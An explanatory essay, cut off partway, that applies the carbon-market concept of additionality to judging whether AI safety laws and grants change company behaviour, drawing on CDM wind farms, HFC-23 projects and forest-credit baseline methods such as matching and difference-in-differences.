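# Would It Have Happened Anyway? Testing Whether AI Safety Spending and Deployment Limits Depend on Outside Pressure

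## What it means for a safety measure to be additional

An action is additional if it would not have happened without some outside pressure or payment, such as a law, a tax credit, a grant, an investigation or a public campaign. Carbon traders, aid agencies and tax economists have argued about additionality for decades, because carbon credits, aid and tax breaks can all pay for things that people might have done anyway. The same problem arises in judging whether a rule or a grant makes AI companies safer.

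Suppose a company doubles its AI safety team from 50 people to 100 in the year a safety law passes. How much of the increase is due to the law?

Suppose a company's safety team grows from 50 people to 100 after a law is passed, and that it would have reached 80 without the law. The law then accounts for 20 of the 50 new people, and only those 20 are additional. Crediting the law with all 50 assumes that the team would otherwise have stayed at 50. Crediting it with none assumes that the company was growing so fast that it would have hired all of them anyway.

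The 80 is the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the law. Nobody can observe it, so a regulator who wants to credit the law with any effect has to estimate it, and that estimate is the baseline. People often use the two words interchangeably, which hides the gap between the estimate and the true number, where much of the trouble starts. A regulator who sets the baseline at 50 when the counterfactual is 80 will credit the law with 30 people it didn't affect. In carbon markets, this mistake is called over-crediting.

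### The term nobody observes

Statisticians write the question as a subtraction:

effect of the pressure = Y(with the pressure) − Y(without the pressure)

Y is the outcome of interest, here the size of the team, so the effect is 100 − 80 = 20. Each Y is called a "potential outcome" because both are possible before the law passes, but only one happens. No one can observe both values for the same person, plot of land or company, so no one can observe the effect itself. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. For example, a child who spends a year on a new arithmetic course cannot also spend that year on the old one.

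Holland describes two ways round the problem, and both rest on assumptions that nobody can test. A laboratory scientist who knows her equipment can assume that yesterday's reading, from before the treatment, is the reading she would get today without it. People make the same kind of assumption when they flick a switch, see the light come on and conclude that the switch did it. This is sensible unless the light had been going on and off by itself beforehand. Crediting the law with all 50 new people assumes that, without the law, this year's team would have been the same size as last year's. That is doubtful at a fast-growing AI company, where headcounts change a good deal even without a new law.

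A statistician would estimate a law's average effect across companies rather than its effect on a single company. The estimate is the difference between the average for companies the law binds and the average for companies it does not. This works only if the two groups would have behaved alike under the same rules, and often they would not have. In a voluntary programme, for example, companies that meant to act anyway tend to join first, so members look better than non-members even if the programme did nothing. This is known as self-selection. The estimate also cannot show whether the law changed what any particular company did. And because only a handful of companies train the largest models, the averages may be unreliable.

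Better record-keeping does little to settle what would have happened anyway. In *Modeling the measurement of carbon dioxide removal*, Wilson (2024) separates counterfactual uncertainty from doubts about whether a project ran as planned and doubts about the underlying science. Wilson also suspects that there may be no single baseline. What a forest would have stored over a century without a carbon project depends on how far the climate warms, and several warming paths are still possible. Similarly, how much a safety team would have grown without a law depends on whether investors would have kept paying and whether a rival would have had an accident. The law's effect is therefore better reported as a range than as a single figure. If a team of 100 would otherwise have reached between 60 and 95 people, the law added between 5 and 40.

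### Which pressure, which outcome, what period

The subtraction can't be done until someone specifies what "without the pressure" means. *Epidemiologic measures and policy formulation* gives the example of smoking a pack a day, which can cause lung cancer compared with not smoking and prevent it compared with smoking two packs. The effect of smoking a pack a day is undefined without a comparison. Similarly, a safety law can add 20 people compared with no law but subtract 10 compared with the tougher bill that nearly passed.

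Additionality has long caused confusion in carbon markets. Gillenwater (2012), in *What is Additionality?*, reviewed the definitions used in climate policy and found most of them vague about which intervention the baseline leaves out. People in the field often say that a project "would not have occurred otherwise", and Gillenwater (2012), in *How do you explain additionality?*, responds, "Otherwise, except for what?" The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, compares emissions with what they would be without the project, but this doesn't show whether the policy caused the project. Similarly, a team would always have been smaller without a given hire, but that doesn't show that a law caused the hire.

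Trexler, Broekhoff and Kosloff (2006), in *A Statistically-driven Approach to Offset-based GHG Additionality Determinations*, first ask whether the chance to earn carbon credits was a decisive reason for a project, then ask whether the project would have happened if no project could earn credits. Gillenwater points out that these are different questions, and for a safety law the answers could differ greatly. If only one company were exempt from the law, its rivals would still have to hire safety researchers, so researchers would stay expensive and a company without them would look bad. Removing the law for everyone would change both of those conditions. The date of the removal matters too. If the company began hiring when legislators introduced the bill, a baseline that removes the law only from the day it passed will count those early hires as ones the company would have made anyway. Several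 pressures also often act at once, and removing one leaves the rest in place.

Whether a measure counts as additional also depends on the choice of outcome, Y. Suppose the company responds to the law by moving 20 reliability engineers into the safety department without changing their work. The law has added 20 people to the safety headcount but no hours of safety research. If Y is headcount, this relabelling counts as additional safety work. Even a wholly additional safety team could fail to reduce risk. Gillenwater similarly separates whether a payment caused a project from how much the project cut emissions.

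The choice of period can change the answer just as much. Suppose that under the law the company reaches 100 people at the end of the first year and stays there. Without the law, it would have had 80 at the end of the first year and 100 at the end of the second. The law's effect is then 20 people when measured after one year and zero after two, even though the company had extra people at work in the meantime.

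### Four ways to be additional

That last case shows why a yes or no answer is too crude. The British government's technical guidance of 2008, which Gillenwater quotes, counts an activity as additional to the extent that a policy makes it happen at all, on a larger scale, earlier, or within a given area. Location matters less for a safety team than for a regional subsidy, but the other possibilities apply to both. A law might cause a company to start a safety team it would never have had, enlarge one it already had, or bring forward one it had planned for later.

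Safety work needs a fourth possibility, that the same action would have happened anyway, at the same size and on the same date, but with a worse design. For example, a company might already plan to spend six weeks testing a model before release, and a grant with conditions attached might lead it to hand the testing to outsiders who can publish what they find. The budget and schedule stay the same, so an evaluator who looked only at those would call the grant wasted. Design is also the hardest of the four to measure, because someone has to describe the plan the company would otherwise have followed, and companies rarely write down plans they don't use.

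### What a non-additional payment costs

Suppose a programme pays ten companies $10m each to set up a safety team, and all ten do. Seven of them would have funded the same team themselves, so only three teams are additional. The programme spent $100m, so each additional team cost about $33m, not $10m. In general, the cost per additional team is the payment per company divided by the share of companies that needed it, which here is $10m ÷ 0.3.

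That share is itself a counterfactual, and the cost of an additional team depends heavily on it. An additional team costs $25m if six of the ten companies would have hired anyway, and $100m if nine would have. An evaluator who misjudges just two companies can be wrong about the cost by a factor of three.

Tax specialists call this "buying the base", according to *The Additionality Double Standard* by the American law professors Salzman and Weisbach (2024). The base is everything that would have happened anyway, which the government has to pay for to get the rest. One remedy they describe is to make the programme bigger. If a third of subsidised housing units are non-additional and the goal is 100 extra units, the government can pay for 150. At the rates above, getting ten additional safety teams would mean paying about 33 companies, which won't work if fewer than 33 are worth paying. It also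 assumes that the added companies would need the money as often as the first ten did.

The other $70m pays for teams the seven companies would have funded themselves, so they can withdraw their own money, which economists call crowding out. If they spend the freed money on more safety work, the programme has still produced additional work, though not the work it set out to fund. The $70m adds no safety work if the companies spend the freed money on computing power for the next model.

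### Two kinds of error

A programme can't pay only the three companies that need the money, because nobody knows which three they are. Trexler and colleagues doubt that even reading a developer's mind would settle the matter, because developers themselves may not know what they would have done without the payment. So programmes use questions that can be answered, such as whether a law already requires the project, whether it would pay for itself, and whether others do it unaided.

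Any such test makes mistakes in both directions. A false positive is a company that passes although it would have acted anyway. A false negative is a company that fails although it needed the money. In carbon markets Trexler and colleagues call the results "phantom reductions" and "lost opportunities", and they argue that squeezing one generally swells the other. Here is how that might go for the ten companies, with invented results for each test:

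| Test | Companies paid | Additional teams | Additional teams lost | Cost per additional team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 3 | 0 | $33m |
| Loose | 8 | 3 | 0 | $27m |
| Tighter | 4 | 2 | 1 | $20m |
| Strictest | 1 | 1 | 2 | $10m |

The strictest test looks best on price but yields only one team. Trexler and colleagues give a real-world extreme of a rule that credits only projects with no conceivable purpose besides protecting the climate, such as burning off methane at an abandoned coal mine. Nearly every project that passed would be additional, but a huge number of good projects would get no credit. The equivalent for AI would be to fund only safety work with no commercial value, which would rule out most work that makes a model more reliable.

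One reason for the trade-off between false acceptances and false rejections is that the real additions needing the least outside pressure look most like measures that would have happened anyway. A company that was almost ready to hire a safety team needs only a small push, so a test is more likely to reject the hiring as not additional, as Gillenwater notes of carbon projects. Better information can reduce both errors at once, but a stricter test alone cannot.

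The number of candidates wrongly approved also depends on how many non-additional ones apply. Trexler and colleagues use the analogy of a criminal profile that wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand. If only one person in a million is a criminal, the profile will flag about a thousand innocent people for every guilty one. In their carbon example, non-additional projects could supply five billion tons of reductions, and buyers want about 700 million. A test that wrongly passes 10% of that supply would let in 500 million tons of reductions that would have happened anyway, enough to fill most of the market. These would probably sell first, since a project that was going ahead regardless costs its owner almost nothing extra to offer.

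With demand above five gigatons, the same 500 million tons might be tolerable, and the main concern would be the good projects left out. Trexler and colleagues therefore see the balance as a policy choice that no technical body can make alone. It depends on how much harm each error does, which experts disagree about.

### Is a wasted subsidy the same as a bad offset?

Salzman and Weisbach think carbon markets have been held to an unfair standard. They argue that any subsidy can go to someone who did not need it, and that governments mostly accept this. The American tax credit for low-income housing has helped finance about three million homes, and developers do not have to show that their buildings depended on it. When Congress created a general tax credit for business investment in 1962, economists saw early on that it would reward investments firms were making anyway. The Clinton administration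 proposed in 1993 to credit only investment above a firm's past average, but even that seemed too complicated to be worth it.

Supporters of some programmes see non-additional payments as a strength. Medicare, the American health insurance for people over 65, covers many who could afford their own insurance, and its supporters think this breadth keeps it popular. Other programmes use a proxy, an easily observed trait such as low income that tends to go with need. Only a few require proof in each case. Unemployment insurance, for example, requires recipients to show that they are looking for work. Carbon offset programmes are unusual in investigating each project individually.

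An offset is a reduction in one place that lets somebody emit more in another. If a cap allows 100 tons and a factory buys 5 tons of offsets, the factory and the others under the cap can emit 105 tons, on the understanding that someone outside it emits 5 less. If that reduction would have happened anyway, the offset raises total emissions, whereas a subsidy for the same reduction would only waste money.

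Salzman and Weisbach answer that the line between failing to do good and doing harm is mostly a matter of framing, since housing policy can be about providing homes or about preventing homelessness. The number of housing credits is fixed each year, so every credit that goes to a building that didn't need a subsidy leaves some family without a home. Subsidies have bad actors too. A developer who gentrifies a poor neighbourhood may claim that his subsidised flats make up for the cheap ones that disappeared, when he would have built the new flats without the subsidy.

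The argument about fixed budgets is a good one, because the wasted money could have housed people. Salzman and Weisbach measure both programmes against what their designers hoped for, and both do fall short. But the two differ when compared with having no programme at all. The housing credit wastes public money on a building that would have gone up anyway, but it doesn't reduce the amount of housing, whereas the bad offset raises emissions from 100 tons to 105.

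The developer in Salzman and Weisbach's example does harm with a subsidy because he uses it as an offset, to excuse something else. Salzman and Weisbach concede that accepting non-additionality would not work for carbon offsets, but their reason is that there are so many non-additional projects that they would swamp the market. Gillenwater goes further and treats additionality as part of what makes something an offset.

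A $10m grant for a safety team is a subsidy. If the company would have hired the team anyway, the funder has wasted the money. Now suppose a regulator, in return for the same team, lets the company release a model that it would otherwise have had to hold back. The team is no more additional, but now the public is exposed to a riskier release and gets nothing in return. A funder can reasonably use the loose test and accept some waste, but a regulator making that trade probably needs something close to the strictest test, even if that means turning down some honest offers.

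Or it can avoid the trade-off. Trexler and colleagues mention that the American market in sulphur dioxide permits never had an additionality problem, because the cap covered all the emissions and regulators needed only to check the total at the end of the year. A law that required every developer to run the same tests before release would share that advantage, since an inspector could enforce it without asking what anyone would have done otherwise. Finding out what the law had changed would still require asking what developers would have done without it.

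## Wind farms under the Clean Development Mechanism

The Clean Development Mechanism (CDM) is the world's largest carbon offset programme, and every project that applies must show that it is additional. Governments set up the CDM under the Kyoto Protocol, in which only rich countries promised to limit their emissions. A rich country could meet part of its promise by paying for cuts in a developing one. The United Nations issues one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide that a project avoids. The developer sells the credit to a company with an emissions limit, which may then emit an extra tonne.

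A wind farm earns credits because its electricity replaces other grid electricity, much of which comes from coal in a country like India. If the wind farm would have been built anyway, its credits are bad offsets. *Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?* (Calel, Colmer and colleagues, 2025) projects that the programme will have generated 10.65 billion credits by 2030, covering about as many tonnes as the United States and Europe together emitted in 2019.

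To get credits, a developer writes a document describing the project and arguing that it is additional. The developer's government checks the document, followed by an accredited auditor, and then the CDM's Executive Board decides.

### The four tests

The Clean Development Mechanism's *Tool for the demonstration and assessment of additionality* (2012) sets out the usual procedure. The developer begins by listing realistic alternatives to the project. For a wind farm, these might be building the same farm without credits, building a gas plant that supplies as much electricity, or building nothing.

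Under the next test, legal surplus, a project is additional only if no law already requires it. The developer removes every illegal option from the list of alternatives, and if only the project is left, it fails. For example, if the law makes landfill owners burn off their methane, an owner can't earn credits for doing so. This is probably the easiest of the four tests to check, but an illegal alternative can stay on the list if the developer shows that the authorities systematically fail to enforce the law and that most people ignore it. The landfill owner could then earn credits for obeying the law. That's reasonable in one sense, since the methane would otherwise have escaped, but it also means that a country can earn more credits by leaving its laws unenforced.

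The developer then takes an investment test, a barrier test, or both. The investment test asks whether the project would have paid for itself without the credits. The barrier test asks whether something, such as a shortage of trained engineers, would have stopped the project without the credits while leaving at least one alternative open. *Carbon Credits and Additionality* (Barata, 2016) describes a long argument over factories that want credits for saving energy. Their owners often admit that the savings would cover the cost, but say that companies don't give such projects priority. That may well be true, but an auditor would still struggle to tell a factory that will never get round to the work from one that plans to do it next year.

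The last test, common practice, treats a project as non-additional if similar developers already do the same thing without support. A developer can still pass by pointing to an essential difference between its project and theirs. Outsiders can look up most of the facts, an advantage over the other two tests, but someone has to decide which projects are similar. A 90-megawatt wind farm in a state full of 5-megawatt ones could be judged either common practice or new. That decision matters even more because a project that is the first of its kind passes under the tool without any further test.

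### Working through an investment test

For wind farms, the investment test usually compares the project's internal rate of return with a benchmark, the return that investors require. The internal rate of return is the interest rate, r, at which the project's future income is worth exactly what the project cost to build. If the income is the same every year for 20 years, r solves this equation:

building cost = yearly income × (1 − (1 + r)^−20) ÷ r

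A project passes if its return is below the benchmark without the credits and above it with them.

Here is an invented wind farm, with a tariff, lifetime, maintenance bill and interest rate close to those that Calel and colleagues report for India. It costs 500 million rupees to build. Each year it sells 21 million kilowatt-hours at 3.5 rupees per kilowatt-hour, which brings in 73.5 million rupees, and spends 8 million on maintenance. That leaves 65.5 million a year, a return of 11.7%. Investors want 12%, so they would turn it down. Credits worth 8 million rupees a year raise the return to 13.5%, which is enough for them to invest.

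The verdict depends on very small differences:

| Assumption | Return without credits | Benchmark | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 11.7% | 12% | Additional |
| Building costs 3% less | 12.1% | 12% | Not additional |
| 3% more wind power | 12.2% | 12% | Not additional |
| Investors accept 11.5% | 11.7% | 11.5% | Not additional |

The Clean Development Mechanism's tool accounts for this by requiring a sensitivity analysis, in which the developer varies the important assumptions over a realistic range and shows that the answer stays the same. The wind farm above would fail, since a 3% change is well within that range.

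But a developer can pass the sensitivity analysis by adjusting several inputs at once. Suppose the developer adds 5% to the building cost, takes 5% off the expected output and argues that investors need 13%. The return falls to 10%. A 10% improvement in either building costs or sales raises it only to about 11.7%, so the same wind farm passes comfortably. None of the three adjustments would look strange to an auditor. Calel and colleagues report that about a quarter of the interest rates in applications differ from the average for the same state and year by more than a percentage point, so even honest developers could disagree by more than the gap in the example.

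The developer supplies most of these figures because it has the turbine quotes, wind measurements and loan terms. The tool requires developers to show their working and use standard market figures, but lets them choose among several ways to set the benchmark. According to Calel and colleagues, many applications rely on subjective arguments or leave out the underlying data, and the authorities can't verify the results even when the data are included. An AI company that said it couldn't afford a safety team without a grant would have the same advantage over the funder, and probably a larger one, because AI companies are harder to compare with one another than wind farms are.

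### Better sites than the unsubsidised farms

Calel and colleagues judged the Indian wind farms without estimating any project's return. If someone built a poor wind farm without credits, a better one in the same place and year would also have been worth building without credits. In 2011, for example, a developer with CDM support built a 91.8-megawatt wind farm at Jangi, in Gujarat. Another developer finished a 7.5-megawatt farm without support that year at Surajbari, ten miles away. The Surajbari site had less favourable wind and was three miles farther from a substation.

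Let V be a project's value to its developer without credits, and R the lowest value a developer will accept. Someone built Surajbari without credits, so V(Surajbari) ≥ R. If V(Jangi) ≥ V(Surajbari), then V(Jangi) ≥ R, and we can conclude that Jangi's developer didn't need the credits without knowing the value of V or R.

Calel and colleagues applied this reasoning to 1,346 Indian wind farms built between 1992 and 2013, 476 of which had registered for credits. They located each farm to the nearest village, estimated its output from hourly weather records and calculated its distance from the grid. They assumed every farm used the same turbine model, so that a poor choice of turbine wouldn't make a farm seem to need more support. They counted a supported farm as plainly profitable if someone had built an unsupported farm in the same state and year that was no larger, no windier and no closer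 to the grid. Size matters because planning costs are largely fixed, so a bigger farm spreads them over more electricity. They compared farms within the same state and year because each state set its own price for wind power.

By this definition, 257 of the 476 supported farms were plainly profitable. They received about 27 million of the 53 million credits, or 52%. A lottery among all the wind farms would have given them fewer credits 996 times out of 1,000, so the CDM did worse than chance at avoiding them. Calel and colleagues think this is partly because the Indian authorities wanted the projects that would contribute most to development, which tended to be large farms on good sites.

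The 52% is a lower bound because the method finds only the most obvious cases. If nobody built a worse farm nearby that year, the method misses a supported farm that would have gone ahead anyway. Wind farms missing from the data can only lower the count, since each might have been a plainly profitable farm or the worse one nearby needed to identify it. Experts had also expected the CDM to do well in India, because high building costs seemed to be holding wind power back.

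The 52% is a lower bound only if the supported farms had no hidden disadvantages. Perhaps Jangi was harder to build on than the data suggest. To allow for this, Calel and colleagues required the unsupported farm to be much worse on all three measures, with size and wind at least a sixth lower and distance from the grid at least 20% greater. The figure then fell from 27 million credits to 16 million, or about 30% of the total. Comparing only farms in the same village and year left about 4 million. Much of that drop comes from having fewer farms to compare, so it doesn't show that the other credits were good. It does mean that the 52% depends on how similar two farms in the same state are.

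Some of the small farms may also have been built by companies seeking a tax break. India let wind farm owners write off most of the cost against tax in the first year. This was worth more to companies with large profits elsewhere, so they might build poor wind farms that a specialist would reject. Calel and colleagues still found about 17 million credits going to plainly profitable farms, a third of the total, when they looked only at developers with at least one CDM project.

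The best evidence for the method comes from about 200 projects that the CDM approved but Calel and colleagues could not match to any finished wind farm. If developers dropped these projects because they were unprofitable even with credits, few should look clearly profitable on paper. Only 6.8% do, compared with 54% of the registered farms that were built. This gap would be hard to explain if size, wind and distance had little to do with profit.

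Calel and colleagues calculate that the other wind farms could have made up for the bad credits only if each of their credits represented 2.12 tonnes of real cuts instead of one. Those farms would have to have prompted the building of half of India's unsupported wind power, which seems unlikely. The paper's estimate for the whole CDM, 6.1 billion tonnes of extra emissions, is much less certain because it applies the Indian wind result to every kind of project in every country.

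### Electricity missing from the accounts

Another way to check an investment test is to redo the developer's calculations. *Evidence of non-additional pig manure offset projects*, an April 2026 preprint by Badgley and Chay from the research group CarbonPlan, does this for Chinese pig farms. The farms collect methane from manure and burn it, which greatly reduces the warming it causes by turning it into carbon dioxide and water. They sell their credits to companies that buy offsets voluntarily, but use a method and an additionality test from the CDM.

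Many farms burn the methane to make heat or electricity, so they buy less energy. Badgley and Chay found 49 projects that planned to use this energy but left the savings out of their accounts, and compared each project's missing savings with the extra income it said it needed to be worthwhile.

One project, which covers eight farms in Guangdong province, expects to receive 423,531 credits a year. According to its application, it would be viable without credits if its fertiliser sales, forecast at 19.8 million yuan a year, were 17.46% higher, which is another 3.46 million yuan a year. Government statistics suggest that the farms spend about 12.9 million yuan a year on electricity, all of which the project's generators could supply. Using a fifth of the new electricity would save the farms more than 3.46 million yuan a year.

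Badgley and Chay classed 18 of the 74 projects they considered as non-additional, and those 18 account for 31% of the expected credits. The share was much higher among projects that generate electricity (14 of 22) than among those that only make heat (4 of 27). That's partly because the statistics show farms in many provinces burning no coal, so heat projects there would save almost nothing. At least one heat project in such a province is, by its own account, replacing a coal boiler. When Badgley and Chay assumed that heat could replace up to a tenth of a farm's electricity bill, the number of non-additional heat projects rose from 4 to 8.

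The estimate could also be too high. No project specifies exactly how much of the new energy its barns will use, so Badgley and Chay assume that the barns use as much as they can. The results for individual projects are also uncertain. Using newer statistics barely changed the overall share, at 27.8% of credits, but reversed the results for nine projects.

A project can fail the test and still be additional. Badgley and Chay show that 18 projects fail once someone counts the electricity, which is damning for the auditors who approved them. But some of those farmers might still have kept their open manure ponds without the credits, because they had no spare cash or had never considered changing them. Calel and colleagues have stronger evidence here, because developers actually built the unsupported wind farms.

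### How many credits were real?

Probst, Toetzke and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects*, combined 14 studies of 2,346 projects, under the CDM and other programmes. For each kind of project they estimated what share of the credits matched real cuts:

share = additional fraction × tonnes cut ÷ credits issued

If a project received 100 credits and cut emissions by 80 tonnes, half of them additional, the share would be 40%. The share therefore falls both when credits pay for projects that would have happened anyway and when projects' achievements are exaggerated.

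| Kind of project | Share of credits matched by real cuts |
|---|---|
| Destroying HFC-23, an industrial waste gas | 68% |
| Avoiding deforestation | 25% |
| Destroying sulphur hexafluoride, another industrial gas | 16% |
| Efficient cookstoves | 11% |
| Wind power in China | No significant effect, counted as 0% |
| Managing American forests differently | No significant effect, counted as 0% |

Overall, 812 million of the 972 million credits, or more than five in six, probably did not represent real cuts. This total excludes the Indian wind farms because Probst and colleagues needed a best estimate for each kind of project, and Calel and colleagues give only a minimum.

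The zeros are somewhat uncertain. The wind figure comes from a study that found no significant evidence that Chinese wind farms with support were less profitable than those without it. That is weaker than showing there is no difference, and if some of those credits were real, the overall share would be higher. The 972 million credits are also only about a fifth of all those issued, and they come from the kinds of project that researchers chose to study. Probst and colleagues think problems elsewhere make 812 million a minimum, which may be right, but their figures don't measure the quality of the remaining credits.

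### Making waste in order to destroy it

HFC-23 has the best score in the table and is the most notorious case in the history of the CDM. It is a very powerful greenhouse gas that forms when factories make a common refrigerant. Destroying it costs money and earns no revenue, so without credits or a law, factories would release it. Projects to destroy it are almost certainly additional and would easily pass an honest investment test.

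The number of credits depended on how much HFC-23 a factory destroyed, so a factory could earn more credits by making more of the gas. Calel and colleagues describe earlier research showing that refrigerant factories in China and Russia ran overtime to do this, because the credits were worth far more than the refrigerant. Probst and colleagues summarise a study which found that two CDM factories made less HFC-23 in periods when they couldn't claim credits for it. In Russia, under a sister programme to the CDM, factories began making more waste gas as soon as it could earn them more credits.

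A 68% score means that factories made roughly one and a half times as much HFC-23 as they would have without the credits. For sulphur hexafluoride, the figure is about six times. The CDM's Executive Board changed its method for HFC-23, but most factories never used the new version because they had stopped claiming credits after demand fell.

The four tests would not have caught this, because they check whether a project would have happened anyway, not whether the payment might make the original problem worse. Paying an AI company for each dangerous flaw it repairs could go wrong in the same way, since the company also decides how carefully to build the model.

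### The reward for not passing a law

The legal-surplus test also gives governments a bad incentive. Suppose a country's landfills earn credits for burning off methane. If its parliament makes burning compulsory, new projects of that kind can no longer qualify and landfill owners lose income from abroad, so the government has a reason not to pass the law. The investment test similarly discourages subsidies, because a generous price for wind power makes wind farms profitable and so disqualifies them.

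By 2005 the Board had answered this with a rule that let developers leave out of their baselines any policy favouring cleaner technology that a government had adopted since November 2001. So a country could introduce a wind subsidy without losing its credits. Developers also had to leave out policies adopted since December 1997 that favoured dirtier technology, so that a government couldn't raise its baseline by subsidising coal. The rule works better for subsidies than for legal requirements, because the legal-surplus test still rules out alternatives that break the law.

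Leaving national subsidies out of the calculation protects governments that act, but it changes what the test measures. Suppose the invented wind farm also receives a national subsidy of half a rupee per kilowatt-hour, the amount India paid under one of its schemes. Its return without credits rises from 11.7% to 14.1%, enough for investors to build it. If the developer leaves the subsidy out, the return is 11.7% again and the wind farm counts as additional. The baseline then has neither credits nor subsidy, whereas measuring the effect of the credits requires removing only the credits. On subsidies, the Clean Development Mechanism's tool provides only that a developer's income may include them, and refers to the Board's guidance on national policies.

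Governments' motives are hard to prove either way. In late 2009 the Board rejected a group of Chinese wind farms because it suspected that China had lowered its wind tariffs to keep them eligible. But the tariffs could equally have fallen because turbines had become cheaper. Anyone who applies a legal-surplus test to AI safety grants will face the same difficulty, because companies that receive grants for voluntary testing would have a reason to oppose a law requiring it.

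### Setting one baseline for everyone

Instead of relying on the developer for these figures, a regulator can set a standardised baseline in advance for a whole country or type of project. CDM wind farms already use a similar method to count their credits. Most multiply their output by the average emissions of the regional grid, so a developer can't choose a more favourable number. A regulator can also standardise the additionality test, by listing technologies that qualify automatically or setting a level of emissions that projects have to beat.

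This makes applications cheaper and leaves less to argue about, but it brings back self-selection. For example, a regulator might set a baseline of 80 tonnes a year for ten factories of the same size, three of which emit 70 tonnes and seven of which emit 90. The three cleaner factories would receive 10 credits each for changing nothing. If one of the others cut its emissions from 90 tonnes to 75, it would receive 5 credits, and the regulator would have issued 35 credits for 15 tonnes of real cuts. Lowering the baseline to 70 would stop the free credits, but the factory that could go from 90 to 75 would then receive nothing and might not make the cut.

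American forest projects seem to have gone wrong in this way. The baseline was often the average carbon in similar forests nearby, and the landowners who joined had already been cutting fewer trees than average for decades. A standardised baseline can also be too strict. Probst and colleagues report that Verra and the Gold Standard, two of the largest offset registries, have stopped accepting wind farms in most countries. This excludes many bad projects, along with any good ones.

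The CDM no longer takes new applications. Its successor, the Paris Agreement Crediting Mechanism, follows rules governments agreed at Glasgow in 2021. A developer must still show that a project is additional and goes beyond what any law requires. The assessment must now consider all relevant national policies, so the wind farm with a 14.1% return should fail. Baselines must also be below business as usual. A method can base them on the best affordable technology, the average of the best-performing similar projects, or past emissions adjusted downwards. All of these favour the stricter choice in the factory example, and they will probably deny credit to some real emission cuts.

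Counting national policies again gives governments a reason not to adopt them, but the Paris Agreement also discourages them from selling credits for projects that would have happened anyway. Nearly every country now has its own emissions target. If India authorises a sale of credits towards another country's target, it must add those tonnes back to its own total. Selling credits for a wind farm that would have been built anyway would leave India further from its target, so its government has a reason to turn such projects away. This works only if the target is tight, because a country already on course to emit less than its target can sell such credits and still meet it.

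Economists writing for VoxDev, a website on development research, are less hopeful because they think the Paris trading rules and new schemes in China and India are similar enough to the CDM to repeat its problems. The Glasgow agreement also allows credits from approved CDM projects into the Paris system. Calel and colleagues cite an estimate of about 3 billion such credits.

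## Credits for avoided deforestation

Forest owners can earn carbon credits for leaving trees standing. Clearing a forest releases much of the carbon stored in it, so a project that prevents clearing keeps carbon dioxide out of the air. These projects are called REDD+, short for "reducing emissions from deforestation and forest degradation". They supplied two-thirds of the 228 million land-use credits, excluding those from farming, traded in 2021, according to *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work* (West, Wunder and colleagues, 2023).

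With wind farms, the dispute is over whether someone would have built them anyway. A forest project may depend entirely on its credits and still achieve nothing, if its rangers are guarding trees that nobody was going to cut. The number of credits therefore depends on an estimate of how much forest would have disappeared:

credits = (baseline loss − observed loss) × tonnes of carbon dioxide per hectare

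Suppose a project's developer estimates that a forest would lose 1,000 hectares a year without the project, and the forest actually loses 500. If clearing a hectare releases 400 tonnes of carbon dioxide, the developer receives 500 × 400 = 200,000 credits a year. But if the forest would have lost only 500 hectares a year without the project, the developer's baseline is double the correct figure, and none of the credits represents avoided emissions.

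### Forecasting the loss

Most existing projects use a baseline that the developer fixes in advance, usually for ten years. The developer picks a "reference region" with similar terrain, roads and laws, measures how fast it lost forest over the previous ten years or so, and assumes that rate will continue. The developer can't extend the project site's own record because the site is nearly all forest when the project begins, and so seems to have lost almost nothing.

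Some methods apply the region's deforestation rate directly to the site, so if the region loses 1% of its forest a year, the site is assumed to lose 1% too. Others map which patches of forest are most at risk, assign the region's expected loss to the riskiest patches first, and count the loss that falls inside the project. Different algorithms produce different maps, and the rules accept many of them. West, Bomfim and Haya (2024), in *Methodological issues with deforestation baselines compromise the integrity of carbon offsets*, built baselines for four real projects under each of the four methods that the registry Verra had approved. On average, a project's highest baseline was more than 14 times its lowest. A higher baseline earns more credits, so confirming that a developer followed the rules does little to show that the number of credits is right.

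A forecast can also be wrong even if nobody manipulated it. Brazil cracked down on deforestation after 2004, and forest loss fell sharply until 2012. Projects with baselines from before the crackdown could earn credits for reductions that the government had caused.

The alternative is to choose similar places outside the project, watch them over the same years and use their forest loss as the baseline. A crackdown or a fall in the price of beef then affects both the project and the places it is compared with. It is hard to decide which places are similar enough.

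### Matching

Matching pairs each piece of a project with similar forest elsewhere. In *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits*, Swinfield, Williams and colleagues (2026) match squares 30 metres across. For each sampled square in a project, they look for squares outside the project in the same country and type of ecosystem, with the same land cover when the project began and five and ten years earlier. From these they choose the one closest in elevation, slope, travel time to a town and amount of forest nearby.

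To combine metres of height with minutes of travel, they use a formula called the Mahalanobis distance:

d = √[(x − y)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − y)]

Here x and y list the traits of the two squares, and S records how much each trait varies and which traits vary together. Dividing by S puts the traits on one scale and avoids counting the same difference twice when, say, high ground is also steep. Once every square has a partner, the estimated effect is the partners' rate of forest loss minus the project's. If 8% of the partners lose their forest and 6% of the project's squares do, the estimate is two percentage points.

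Matching assumes that nothing missing from the list affects both where people set up projects and how much forest people clear. Swinfield and colleagues acknowledge gaps in their list, such as the lack of good data on land values. They used travel time to a clinic in 2019 instead. But a town with a clinic may have no sawmill, and by 2019 some projects had been running long enough to affect the roads and therefore travel times.

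An owner's intentions are even harder to observe. If owners tend to offer forests they never meant to clear, the partners will lose more forest than the project even if the project does nothing. This is self-selection again, and adding more squares doesn't correct it.

### Difference-in-differences

A comparison can also allow for some differences that nobody has measured, by looking at changes instead of levels:

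effect = (project after − project before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

Suppose a project area lost 300 hectares of forest a year before the project and 250 afterwards, while a comparison area went from 500 to 350. The project appears to save 50 hectares a year if we look only at its own area, and 100 if we compare the two areas afterwards. Difference-in-differences gives −50 − (−150) = 100, which means the project area lost 100 hectares a year more than expected from the comparison area's trend.

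The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that forest loss in both areas would have changed by the same amount without the project. Poor soil in one area does not bias the estimate if it lowers forest loss equally in both periods, but a new road that reaches only the comparison area would.

The result also depends on whether "the same amount" means the same number of hectares or the same percentage. The comparison area's loss fell by 150 hectares, or 30%. If the project area's loss would also have fallen by 30% without the project, it would have been 210 hectares, so the project area lost only 40 hectares more than expected. The data from before the project may not show which assumption is right, particularly if they cover only a few years.

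### Synthetic control

Sometimes no single place resembles the project site, but a combination of several does. Economists developed synthetic control for cases like this, such as California's tobacco control programme, where no other single state was a close match.

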